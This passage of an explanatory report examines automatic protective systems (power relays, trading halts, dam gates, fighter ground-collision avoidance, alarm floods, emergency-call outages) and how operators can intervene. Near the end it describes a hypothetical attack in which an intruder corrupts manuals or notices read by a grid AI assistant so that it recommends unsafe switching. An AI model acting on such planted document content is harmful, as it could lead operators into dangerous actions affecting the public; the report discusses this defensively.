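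where Δ is the change that the action itself causes. With L_off at 418, the voltage returns only to about 422 when the reactor disconnects, which is too low to bring it back on.

A wide gap between the two limits makes the protective action last longer than it needs to. That matters little for a reactor, but if the action is cutting off a neighbourhood, it means a longer outage.

### Reversible steps first

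When there is time for more than one step, a system can begin with one that people can undo. A network defence might slow suspicious traffic before blocking it, and block it before shutting down the affected computers. Users then lose a few seconds to a false alarm instead of a working day, but the milder step may waste time the defence needs in a real attack.

Engineers can also wrongly assume that if they can reverse an action, they can reverse its effects. AT&T's network took far longer to recover than its engineers took to undo the error. Restoring power after an outage does not undo the harm to a patient whose ventilator stopped.

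Financial exchanges use one of the mildest possible steps, a short pause in trading. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out that exchanges set the trigger while everyone is calm, so nobody has to choose it during a panic.

### The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it would sell faster if a panic increased the volume.

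*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of what followed. Within 13 minutes the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and prices were falling rapidly. By 2:45:28 p.m. buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell when the price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next, much as each disconnection in Spain raised the voltage for the remaining plants. The safeguard acts if these orders would move the price beyond a limit, which for the E-mini was 6 index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place.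 An auction then set a new starting price.

When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise. By 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was close to its level before the drop.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the recovery happened because the pause let traders supply the missing offers. CME has an interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) notes that the pause came exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day. The fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, so the selling had not simply run out. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the short-term traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, net of sales. The market therefore needed other buyers, and some of them may have needed a few seconds to respond. This evidence doesn't prove that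 the pause caused the recovery, because nobody can know what would have happened without it.

The pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. A committee that reviewed the crash thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

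### When trading halts made things worse

Later halts were less successful. On August 24, 2015, rapid price falls set off 1,278 trading halts in the United States, of which 1,058 affected just 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold many shares and trade like a single one. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes the regulator's findings. Other safeguards had kept nearly half of the shares those funds held from opening on time on the New York Stock Exchange, which made it hard for traders to tell what the funds were worth and apparently helped to trigger the halts. Those delays cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracked Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, even though those shares had opened on schedule.

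People may also change their behaviour when they know where a limit is. A trader who fears being unable to sell later has a reason to sell now. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models a market with a known halt level. In the model, prices became much more volatile as they approached that level, which made the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Market data supported the model's predictions. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts on January 4 and 7, 2016, failed to stabilise the Chinese market and added to its volatility.

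Many physical systems do not have this problem themselves, since water in a reservoir does not flow faster because a gate is about to close, but their users can cause it. If a city announced that it would cut off water below a certain pressure, some households might fill their baths as the pressure fell, which would bring the cutoff closer.

The trigger level also matters, because a low one causes more false halts and a high one misses more real problems. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated markets in which 400 AI agents traded and a fixed rule halted them after an unusually large price move. With agents based on the model DeepSeek, raising the trigger from three standard deviations to five cut false halts by two-thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2 per calm hour. With agents based on Gemini, which moved prices more, the same change cut them by just over a third, from 2.4 to 1.5. A setting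 that suits one group of traders may therefore not suit another.

The system's action at the limit also matters. A limit that triggers a sale protects one trader's account by adding to other traders' losses. In the same simulations, some automatic sales bypassed the halting rule, and a crash that began outside the group of agents ended in collapse in all 150 runs. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* therefore recommends that a hard limit stop trading instead of selling.

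### Protected users

Designers can exempt certain users from a protective action. A grid operator might exclude hospitals and waterworks from load shedding, and a phone company might keep a separate route for emergency calls when it blocks other traffic. These exemptions prevent some of the worst harm from both false and correct trips.

Exempting some users from automatic disconnection shifts the burden to others. If relays have to disconnect 20% of a city's demand to save the grid, and 15% of the demand is exempt, they must cut about 24% of the rest. If too many users are exempt, the relays may not have enough demand left to disconnect. In a computer network, exempting a hospital keeps its staff connected, but it also keeps any intruder who has already reached its computers connected.

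Equipment may be unable to exempt a protected user from disconnection without also exempting the neighbours. If one breaker serves a hospital and 900 homes, keeping the hospital connected keeps the homes connected too. The list of protected users can also be incomplete, like PG&E's records of customers with wells. A person on a ventilator at home may live far from any exempt line, and a reliable battery would probably protect them better than a place on the list.

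### Caps and expiry

A cap limits how much a system may disconnect at once, regardless of its sensor readings. AT&T's protect mode had no effective cap, since a single response cut off every phone on the network.

Consider an invented security program that guards the control computers of a city's 200 pumping stations. When it detects signs of an attack at a station, it isolates that station, which stops the pumps. With no cap, a false signal that appeared everywhere would stop all 200. Suppose instead that the program may isolate at most 5 stations in any ten minutes, and that each isolation expires after fifteen minutes unless a person confirms it. If c is the cap, W the period it covers and E the time to expiry, the largest number isolated at once without confirmation is

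c × (E / W, rounded up) = 5 × 2 = 10.

The program could isolate five stations at noon and five more at 12:10. The first five would reconnect at 12:15, and the program could isolate another five at 12:20. A false signal that lasted an hour could cause 30 isolations, but no more than 10 stations would be isolated at once. If the water tanks in each district hold enough for half an hour, residents might not notice.

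Small details can make the limit ineffective. If the count restarted at fixed times, such as 12:10 and 12:20, the program could isolate five stations just before 12:10, five just after and five more at 12:20, leaving 15 isolated at once. If the program could confirm its own isolations, they would never expire. If it could isolate a station again as soon as the station reconnected, the expiry would barely help the residents there.

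In a real attack, the same cap leaves at least 190 stations exposed. Even if staff confirmed every isolation promptly, the program would need six and a half hours to isolate all 200, and an intruder might reach them much sooner. Staff therefore need a quick way to raise the cap, but an intruder or a mistaken employee could also use it. By the earlier rule for weighing errors, a strict cap makes sense when false signals are common and a wrong isolation is harmful compared with leaving a station exposed. The case for a cap is stronger because losing many stations at once usually does more harm per station than losing a few. A city may cope easily without 10 stations because neighbouring ones can take over, but if all 200 are isolated, none are left to do so.

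Expiry guards against a different danger, which is that people forget a temporary measure and leave it in place. Rosenbacke and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI agents, which can keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. However, expiry may reconnect a station while the attack is still under way. The expiry time also has to give staff long enough to check each station before confirming its isolation. At the rate in this example, one employee would have two minutes per station. If a proper check takes ten minutes, staff will either confirm isolations without checking or let them lapse.

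Caps also require a system that tracks how many automatic actions have occurred. In Spain, no relay received data on how many others had already tripped. A central computer that blocked further trips would have needed fast communication with every plant, and it would have left some plants exposed to damaging voltage.

### Staged release of updates

Staged release caps the harm from a software company's own mistakes. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of its customers' computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 Windows machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

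That would have been an easy fault to catch, because affected computers crashed almost immediately. Rare faults are harder. If an update disables a fraction f of computers, the chance that at least one failure appears among the first n is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fault affects 1 computer in 1,000, a first group of 100 has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. The company would need a first group of roughly 3,000 for a 95% chance. The first group must also resemble the rest, because a trial on office laptops might not reveal a fault that affects only the computers attached to hospital scanners.

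Each stage also has to follow the same procedure. Optus's 15 successful firewall upgrades were no evidence that the sixteenth would work, because an engineer had changed the method. When an update is urgent, a company can shorten the wait between stages, but it will then catch fewer faults that take time to appear.

### A simple monitor that can overrule the controller

Some controllers are too complex to test in every situation. Designers can add a much simpler monitor that checks a few limits and takes over if the controller is about to cross one. The monitor only needs a definition of unacceptable results, not a way to find the best action. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* applies this idea to trading and concludes that the part that must react quickly should be a fixed rule outside the AI model.

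The monitor has to be independent of the controller, or one fault may disable both. It also needs its own limits, because a device that can override everything else can do great damage when it is wrong, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014, handles this problem unusually well. Military pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious from a tight turn. Warnings do not help a pilot who cannot respond. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a page by developers of an open-source version, describes a monitor that continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground elevations. If a collision is highly likely, the monitor commands a separate controller to roll the wings level and climb.

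The designers ranked three requirements:

1. Do no harm. If the system cannot verify its information about the aircraft's orientation, it switches itself off.
2. Do not interfere. It stays inactive unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid hitting the ground.

Avoiding a crash is the last priority because a pilot who experiences needless interventions will turn the system off, and a sudden climb could itself disorient the pilot. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* gives the same order, with avoiding nuisance warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. The requirement to do no harm also limits the rescue manoeuvre, which must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or cause uncontrollable flight, according to *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025).

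### Acting at the last moment

To satisfy the second requirement, the system waits until the pilot has almost no time left. In simplified form, an aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ needs a height of about

h = v·t·sin γ + v²·(1 − cos γ) / (g·(n − 1))

to recover, where t is the time it takes to roll level, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the strength of the pull-up in multiples of g. For a 45-degree dive at 250 metres a second, with one second to roll and a 5g pull-up, h is about 640 metres. The aircraft would otherwise hit the ground in less than four seconds.

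If the system acted at 2,000 metres, it would often interrupt a pilot who was diving on purpose and about to pull up. By 640 metres plus a small margin, a pilot who intended to pull up would normally have started. The system therefore takes control only when the pilot has almost no time left to recover, and the pilot makes every decision before then. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override the system.

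The last possible moment for recovery can come thousands of feet above the ground. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over a Nevada training range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 in the other, and both pilots woke during the climb and helped recover the aircraft. In the system's first rescue, in 2014, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second", a program manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

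The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents, perhaps because the two pages date from different times. Both counts rely on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is less certain for a pilot who was awake than for one who was unconscious.

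The crash record is stronger evidence. The US Air Force had 34 F-16 accidents of this type between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk. At that rate, about 21 would be expected in eight years, but according to the FAA VAIL Project, F-16s had none in more than eight years after the system was installed. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) claim only that the system significantly reduced such accidents on military fighters. Changes in the number of aircraft, flying hours and training could explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

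LeClair and colleagues want to bring the system to small civilian aircraft, and tested a version on 53 flights lasting 61.3 hours. It rarely intervened without need, even at 500 feet above the ground. The test was far too short to show whether the system saves lives. US general aviation had about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours in 2019, so we would expect about 0.0006 fatal accidents in 61 hours of ordinary flying. LeClair and colleagues warn that a badly maintained terrain database could undermine the system. Another evaluation, done for the FAA, measured protection and nuisance separately, and counted wrongly suppressed interventions as nuisances too.

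City systems can copy the fighter system's separation of monitor and controller more easily than its last-moment timing. The ground does not move and the physics of a pull-up is well understood, so an aircraft's computer can calculate the last moment when pulling up would still prevent a crash. On the Iberian grid, the last moment for effective action was hard to identify even afterwards. The fighter system can also switch itself off when its data are doubtful, because a capable pilot is usually flying. If an air-defence battery switched itself off while a missile was approaching, there might be no other way to stop the missile.

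## What does an operator need to intervene in time?

Limits set in advance will not cover every fault, so an operator sometimes has to stop a protective system or take over its work. Whether the operator succeeds depends partly on other people's earlier decisions, such as how many alarms sound in the control room and how often staff practise without the automation.

### Alarm floods

On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded, injuring 26 people. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept entering a vessel but could not leave it. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion,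 two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

If each alarm took ten seconds to read and assess, two operators working without pause could have dealt with only 132 of them. HSE lists the excessive number of alarms among the failings, along with control screens that gave no proper overview of the process. An overview might have shown that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. The explosion might have happened even with fewer alarms, because staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

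An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineering body, lists the manageable alarm rates given in industry standards. An operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes on average, and no more than ten in any ten minutes when the plant is unstable. A flood begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five. The plant should spend less than 1% of its time in a flood.

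The average rate is based on the assumption that an operator needs ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. Ten alarms would then take 100 minutes, so the higher figure is a maximum rather than a comfortable pace. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering says people can possibly keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes for short periods, but only if the alarms are simple.

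Many plants have far exceeded these rates. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares several industries with the recommendations of EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users. A standing alarm is one whose cause is still present.

| Industry | Alarms on an average day | Alarms standing at once, on average | Alarms in the busiest ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA's recommendation | 144 | 9 | 10 |
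| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 50 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 100 | 180 |
| Power | 2,000 | 65 | 350 |
| Other industries | 900 | 35 | 180 |

Alarms in power plants peak at more than one every two seconds. These figures are at least 15 years old and conditions may have improved, but the IChemE Safety Centre wrote in 2021 that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when operators need them most.

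Operators also learn to ignore alarms when too many sound on ordinary days. The easiest remedy is to find the few alarms that repeat most often and fix their settings. For example, an alarm that keeps switching on and off may need a short delay or a wider gap between the levels at which it turns on and off. The guidance also suggests giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority. Software can also hide alarms caused by a known fault, but if it has identified the wrong fault, it may hide the alarm that would have revealed the right one.

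An alarm also has to come early enough. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says operators should have time to carry out their response before the situation gets worse. Designers can gain time by setting the alarm further from the danger point, but the alarm will then sound more often when no response is needed.

### How a national total hid a regional failure

In the Optus outage of September 2025, the control room lacked the information it needed to intervene in time. According to the company's own account, in documents released by the Department of Infrastructure, Optus checked after the firewall work that ordinary calls were connecting, and the national call volume looked normal. But it had no alarm for failed emergency calls.

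A national total could hardly have revealed the problem. Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 is an emergency call, a fifth of those come from the affected regions, and three-quarters of them fail. The national total then falls by

0.001 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.00015,

or 0.015%, which is much smaller than the normal variation from hour to hour.

Counting emergency calls by region would have worked much better. Suppose Optus normally connected 20 an hour in those regions, which is an invented figure. During the outage, it connected 84 over its own network in almost 14 hours, or about six an hour. If calls normally arrive independently, an alarm set to go off at six or fewer an hour would give a false alert only about twice a year. The threshold would have to be lower at night, when fewer people call.

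Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls nationwide before passing them to the state services, didn't notice the failure either. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra saw no evidence of missed or failed calls, because the calls had never reached its systems. Optus now constantly monitors the number of emergency calls, according to The Nightly. A test emergency call from each affected region after the firewall work might have exposed the failure within minutes.

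### What makes an override usable?

An override is a control that lets an operator stop or reverse an automatic action. It must work when the main controller has failed, so a stop button on the screen of a frozen computer is no use. The operator must also know what the override will do. In the F-18 shootdown, the tactical director ordered the launchers into ready status without realising that this would fire a missile.

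The override must also leave the system in a tolerable state. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX only partly did this, because they stopped the stabiliser's motor but left the stabiliser tilted. Finally, the operator must be free to use the override without asking permission, since a phone call to a supervisor could take all the available time.

Metro Vancouver designed and installed an emergency override for the gate at Cleveland Dam in spring 2021. *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)* does not describe how the override works or who may use it. A programming error had opened the gate, which suggests that the override must work independently of that program. For example, a separate valve could let water back into the chamber under the gate and float the gate up.

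Even a reliable override might be too slow for people just below the dam. In 2020, staff took about 16 minutes to close the gate by hand, while one witness thought the river had risen three metres in three minutes. Stopping the gate partway would be quicker than closing it, and would leave the flow only slightly higher if done in the first moments. Once the gate is fully open, the operator has to close it. The operator would therefore need separate, clearly labelled "stop" and "close" commands.

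Operators who can act without asking permission can also cause harm. In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A control room light suggested that the valve had closed. Automatic pumps began to refill the reactor, but the operators believed it held too much water and cut the flow. About half of the core melted.

Operators should have more freedom to use an override when using it by mistake would do less harm. Anyone in the control room at Cleveland Dam could reasonably be allowed to stop a moving gate, because a needless stop in normal weather does little damage. Switching off a reactor's emergency cooling by mistake could do much more harm, so designers might require a second person to check an independent instrument first.

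### Bainbridge's argument about automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why operators may struggle even with good displays. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. People are poor at watching for rare events, and taking over may demand more skill than running the plant by hand on an ordinary day, because something unusual has usually already gone wrong.

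Automation also removes the practice that builds this skill. Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, and that people remember how a plant works only if they regularly apply the knowledge and see the results. An operator who has been controlling a process by hand also knows how it has behaved recently. Bainbridge observed that operators in manually controlled plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a machine during an emergency has only seconds to do this.

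An automatic controller can make it harder to intervene in time by compensating for a growing fault. The readings look normal until the controller reaches its limit, and the operator then takes over a plant in worse condition than those readings suggested.

Bainbridge noted that many operators of automated plants had first learned to run them by hand, and warned that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

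Her argument does not show that a plant would be safer without automation. Suppose people running a process by hand would make ten dangerous errors a year. If an automated version hands control to them once a year and they fail half the time, it has one dangerous failure every two years. It is still 20 times safer, even with operators who lack practice.

### Do drills and manual practice help?

Some of the best evidence comes from airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

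This supports Bainbridge's view more for mental skills than for physical ones. It also suggests that an hour of manual control each month may not be enough if operators pay little attention the rest of the time. Casner and colleagues thought mental skills might depend on how actively pilots followed what the automation was doing.

Drills also have to vary. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots mostly responded appropriately and in similar ways when an emergency occurred as it had in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when the same emergency came unexpectedly. Passing the same drill every year may therefore be weak evidence that a plant's staff can handle an unexpected emergency.

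Both studies are small, and neither measures whether drills reduce real accidents. Airline pilots also probably train in simulators more often than most control-room staff.

A December 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine gives some evidence for keeping manual skills. Attackers took remote control of breakers at three power distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff travelled to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. The evidence is limited because there was no similar company without manual skills to compare them with.

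Group exercises mostly test coordination. The Department of Infrastructure's *Exercise Disconnect and Reconnect* summarises an exercise that Australian officials held in Canberra on October 20, 2025, a month after the Optus failure, to simulate an emergency-call outage. Participants discussed making more use of a "communications bridge", a teleconference that any carrier or emergency service in the system can start when it suspects a problem. An ambulance service could use it to raise an alarm before a carrier had noticed anything. The exercise may well have revealed gaps, but it cannot show how staff would perform at 3 a.m. without notice.

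Practising on the live system is more realistic but can cause an accident. A dam owner could have staff move the gate by hand on a dry day, after checking that nobody is in the river below. A grid operator could hardly rehearse a voltage collapse on the real grid and would need a simulator. Either exercise should sometimes include a wrong reading, since operators at both Milford Haven and Three Mile Island had misleading information about a valve.

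### After the automatic action

People can rarely stop a relay before it trips, but they usually have minutes or hours to act afterwards. Their first job is to find out whether the danger was real and whether it is still there. They should use a measurement that the automatic system did not use, because a faulty sensor will give the same wrong reading again. After a fast trip in California, crews generally inspect the power line for damage before turning the power back on. This lengthens the outage, but restoring power to a broken wire could start the fire that the trip prevented.

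Restoring power everywhere at once after a long outage can cause another shutdown, because refrigerators and heaters that normally run at different times all start together. Suppose a supply line can carry 100 units and serves six districts, each of which normally draws 10 but draws 25 for the first half hour after an outage. Reconnecting all six at once would require 150 units and trip the line again. If operators reconnect four districts first, those districts draw 100. Half an hour later they draw 40, so operators can reconnect the other two, which draw 50, for a total of 90.

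A real operator would leave a larger margin. Operators must also reconnect customers along with the lines, because a lightly loaded line produces reactive power and raises the voltage, as happened in Spain. A phone network can similarly let phones register in groups, which could have reduced the surge after AT&T's protect mode. There is usually a strong case for reconnecting hospitals and waterworks first, though a hospital with working generators may need power less urgently than a block of flats where people rely on medical equipment.

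Managers then have to decide whether to switch the automation back on. The owner of Cleveland Dam could plan to leave its gate down for a whole winter, but few protective systems can stay off that long. A power grid without relays would be too dangerous to run.

An intermediate option is to let the system raise alarms but not act. Someone then has to be ready to respond at any hour. There are 168 hours in a week, so covering one post takes at least five people working ordinary weeks. A company that has cut its control-room staff because of automation may not have them.

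### Warning people below a dam

Residents cannot override the system, so they need enough warning to protect themselves. *Alarms being installed on B.C. river and dam following fatal water release* (Contant, 2021) reported in April 2021 that Metro Vancouver was installing six audio alarms with visible signals along the river below Cleveland Dam. A senior Metro Vancouver official had told North Shore News that a warning would have to reach people all along the river, not only at the dam.

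A warning works only if

x / u − T_alarm > T_escape,

where x is a person's distance from the gate, u is the speed of the rising water, T_alarm is the time between the release and the alarm, and T_escape is the time the person needs to get out. If the water travels at 3 metres a second and the alarm sounds after 30 seconds, somebody 900 metres downstream has four and a half minutes to escape. At 180 metres, the person has only 30 seconds. (The speed and the delay are invented.) Parts of the canyon have nearly vertical walls, so people there may need longer than the alarm gives them. For them, fences and a slower gate probably matter more than a louder alarm.

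A sensor on the gate can set off the alarm sooner than a gauge in the river, but it should be independent of the gate's controller. The alarm must also be rare enough for people to take seriously. In wet seasons, the old gate moved almost continuously, and anglers would have learned to ignore an alarm that sounded every time. Metro Vancouver's *What to do in an emergency* says the alarms are for a large, unscheduled release. It advises people to get away from the river as quickly as possible, so nobody has to work out what has happened before acting.

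The dam's owner also uses an alert app, which can reach people before they enter the river, but somebody fishing in the canyon may not look at a phone. After surveying river users and assessing the risk to the public, the owner scheduled a long-term warning system for installation in 2025 and 2026.

### A second way to reach emergency services

About 85% of calls to Australian emergency services come from mobile phones, according to iTnews' *Labor orders comprehensive review of triple zero legislation*. Schott wanted the public to know that switching a call to another carrier can take up to a minute. The simplest alternative is often to borrow a phone on a different carrier, if anyone nearby has one.

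A fallback can also disappear unnoticed. iTnews reports that an estimated 1.7 million Samsung phones had software that could place emergency calls over Vodafone's network only through its closed 3G service.

In September 2026, an Australian Senate inquiry recommended that carriers let each other's customers use their networks during outages, and that people be able to text Triple Zero. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands* says the inquiry examined eight service failures since 2018. Mandatory roaming would help most when a carrier's network has failed completely, because phones could register on another network before anyone needed to call. It might have done little in the Optus outage, when ordinary service still worked and nothing prompted phones to switch networks. A text might have got through if its route avoided the locked gateway.

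Both measures have drawbacks. If millions of phones moved to another carrier at once, they might overload it. Texting is slower than speaking, though it could help people who cannot speak safely. The Department of Infrastructure has been preparing a trial in which an intermediary converts texts to voice calls, so the messages would still depend on the existing call centres.

A carrier can also contact people whose emergency calls failed, as Telstra did after an outage in July 2026. A software fault had reset a time server and spread the wrong time through parts of the network. Telstra first said that emergency calls had largely switched to other carriers as designed, but it later identified 333 unsuccessful or dropped calls, according to IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Leaves Triple‑Zero Callers Stranded As PM Labels Failure 'Deeply Concerning'*. It texted the callers, and 138 replied that they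 needed no help. Another 110 said the same by phone, and six said they did need help. Telstra could not reach the remaining 79 and referred them to the police.

Of the 254 people Telstra reached, six (about 2%) still needed help. The rate could be higher among the 79 it didn't reach, since a person in serious trouble may be unable to answer. These checks are useful only if they happen quickly, so the carrier needs records of failed calls as well as completed ones.

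### Getting residents' reports to the control room

Residents sometimes notice a failure before operators do. During the Optus outage, five people told the company's call centre that they could not reach Triple Zero. Staff treated each report as a problem with one customer's phone and offered troubleshooting. They relied on network monitoring to tell them about outages, but it could not detect this one. The Nightly quotes Rue's explanation that there were therefore "no red flags" for the call centre.

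Counting the reports together would have made the pattern easier to see. Suppose, for illustration, that one customer a day normally reports a failed emergency call because of a faulty phone. Five or more independent reports would then arrive on the same day by chance only about once in nine months, and three or more about once in 12 days. A test call takes a minute or two and a real outage can kill, so investigating after three reports, or even one, would be worth the occasional wasted check.

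Call-centre staff also need a direct line to people who can run that check. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* describes the review's criticism of a workplace culture that slowed the company's response to crises. Optus has since changed its rules for handling such complaints. Similarly, a dam operator or power company could put a phone number on riverside signs or household bills and have it answered by someone with authority to call the control room immediately.

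## What changes when an AI model does the protecting?

A relay trips at a limit chosen by an engineer, so anyone who knows the limit and the delay can predict the trip. An AI model is software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on examples rather than written rules. It can use hundreds of measurements at once and respond to patterns no engineer thought of, but the people who install it usually can't predict everything it will do.

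### What is in use in late 2026

On power grids, the best-documented use of AI is advising operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes software that gives control-room staff recommendations in real time. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an alarm tool from a US national laboratory that runs an AI model on local computers. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project, is developing an assistant that combines trained agents with an alarm function, so far on a simulated grid. Bad advice can cause harm only if an operator follows it.

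Trained models that control physical equipment directly are harder to document. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, is guidance on using AI in the computers that run physical processes. It says some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping equipment in a known safe state. It doesn't name any plants, so it is weak evidence of how much cities rely on such devices. Research on controlling whole transmission grids still takes place mainly in simulators. One example is *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark developed with grid operators. Robotaxis are the most visible exception, since trained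 software already drives them on public streets.

A third use is software that isolates computers or blocks traffic during a cyberattack. CISA mentions autonomous defence of office and industrial networks, but gives no figures for how often such systems act without approval or how many legitimate users they disconnect. Security products have long blocked traffic by fixed rules, so a system described as "autonomous" may or may not use a trained model to make the decision. A city buying such a product would need a list of the actions the product can take without approval.

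### How a trained model differs from a fixed limit

Instead of comparing one measurement with a limit L, as a relay does, a trained model might act when

f(x; θ) > L,

where x is a list of measurements and θ is a set of numbers, often millions of them, that training has adjusted. In the simplest kind of training, a program chooses θ to minimise the average error over N examples:

(1/N) · Σ error(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

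where yᵢ is the right answer for example i. This sum includes only the examples, so it puts no direct constraint on what the model does in a situation unlike any of them. A relay with a limit of 435 kilovolts will trip at 450 even if the voltage has never been that high before. A model trained on voltages between 380 and 420 might also trip, or it might do nothing.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists several ways an AI system can fail in a new situation. It may not act at all, fall back on a rigid routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. For example, a model trained on the North American and Italian blackouts of 2003, when cutting demand would have relieved the surviving lines, might have learned to disconnect customers in any cascade. In Spain, that would have raised the voltage further. Spain's fixed load-shedding relays had the same flaw,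 so the model would not necessarily have done worse. But an engineer could see from the relays' settings that they responded only to frequency, while a similar assumption in the model's parameters would be much harder to find.

The training objective may also leave out people the system affects. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained several controllers on a small simulated grid with 14 substations. One type of controller kept the grid running for an average of 4,484 of 8,064 time steps when its objective combined several goals, and 7,937 when the objective rewarded only survival. A different trained controller kept the grid running for only 89 steps, compared with 847 for a program that did nothing.

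The survival objective worked best, but it doesn't account for who uses the electricity. On a real grid, where software could disconnect some customers to save the rest, designers would have to assign a penalty to each outage. If the penalty depended only on megawatts, a block of flats with ten ventilators would count the same as a warehouse with equal demand. Weighting customers by need would require good records of who they are, and PG&E's incomplete list of households with wells suggests that many utilities lack such records.

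Attackers can also manipulate a model's inputs. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes how an attacker could train a second model on a plant's own data and use it to generate false sensor readings. With language models, attackers can also use text. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to infrastructure, describes a hypothetical grid assistant that reads manuals, incident reports and notices from suppliers. An intruder corrupts one of these sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator under pressure accepts it. A relay could not fail this way because it doesn't read documents.

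An AI model is also harder to test. A technician can check a relay by raising the test voltage past its limit and timing the trip, but a model with many inputs has far too many possible situations to test them all. By the calculation used earlier for staged updates, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent tests without a failure, and the result applies only to situations like those in the tests. Large language models are harder still to test because engineers usually build some randomness into their output. CISA says these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because they can be unreliable and invent plausible but false information.

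### A simulated week on the grid

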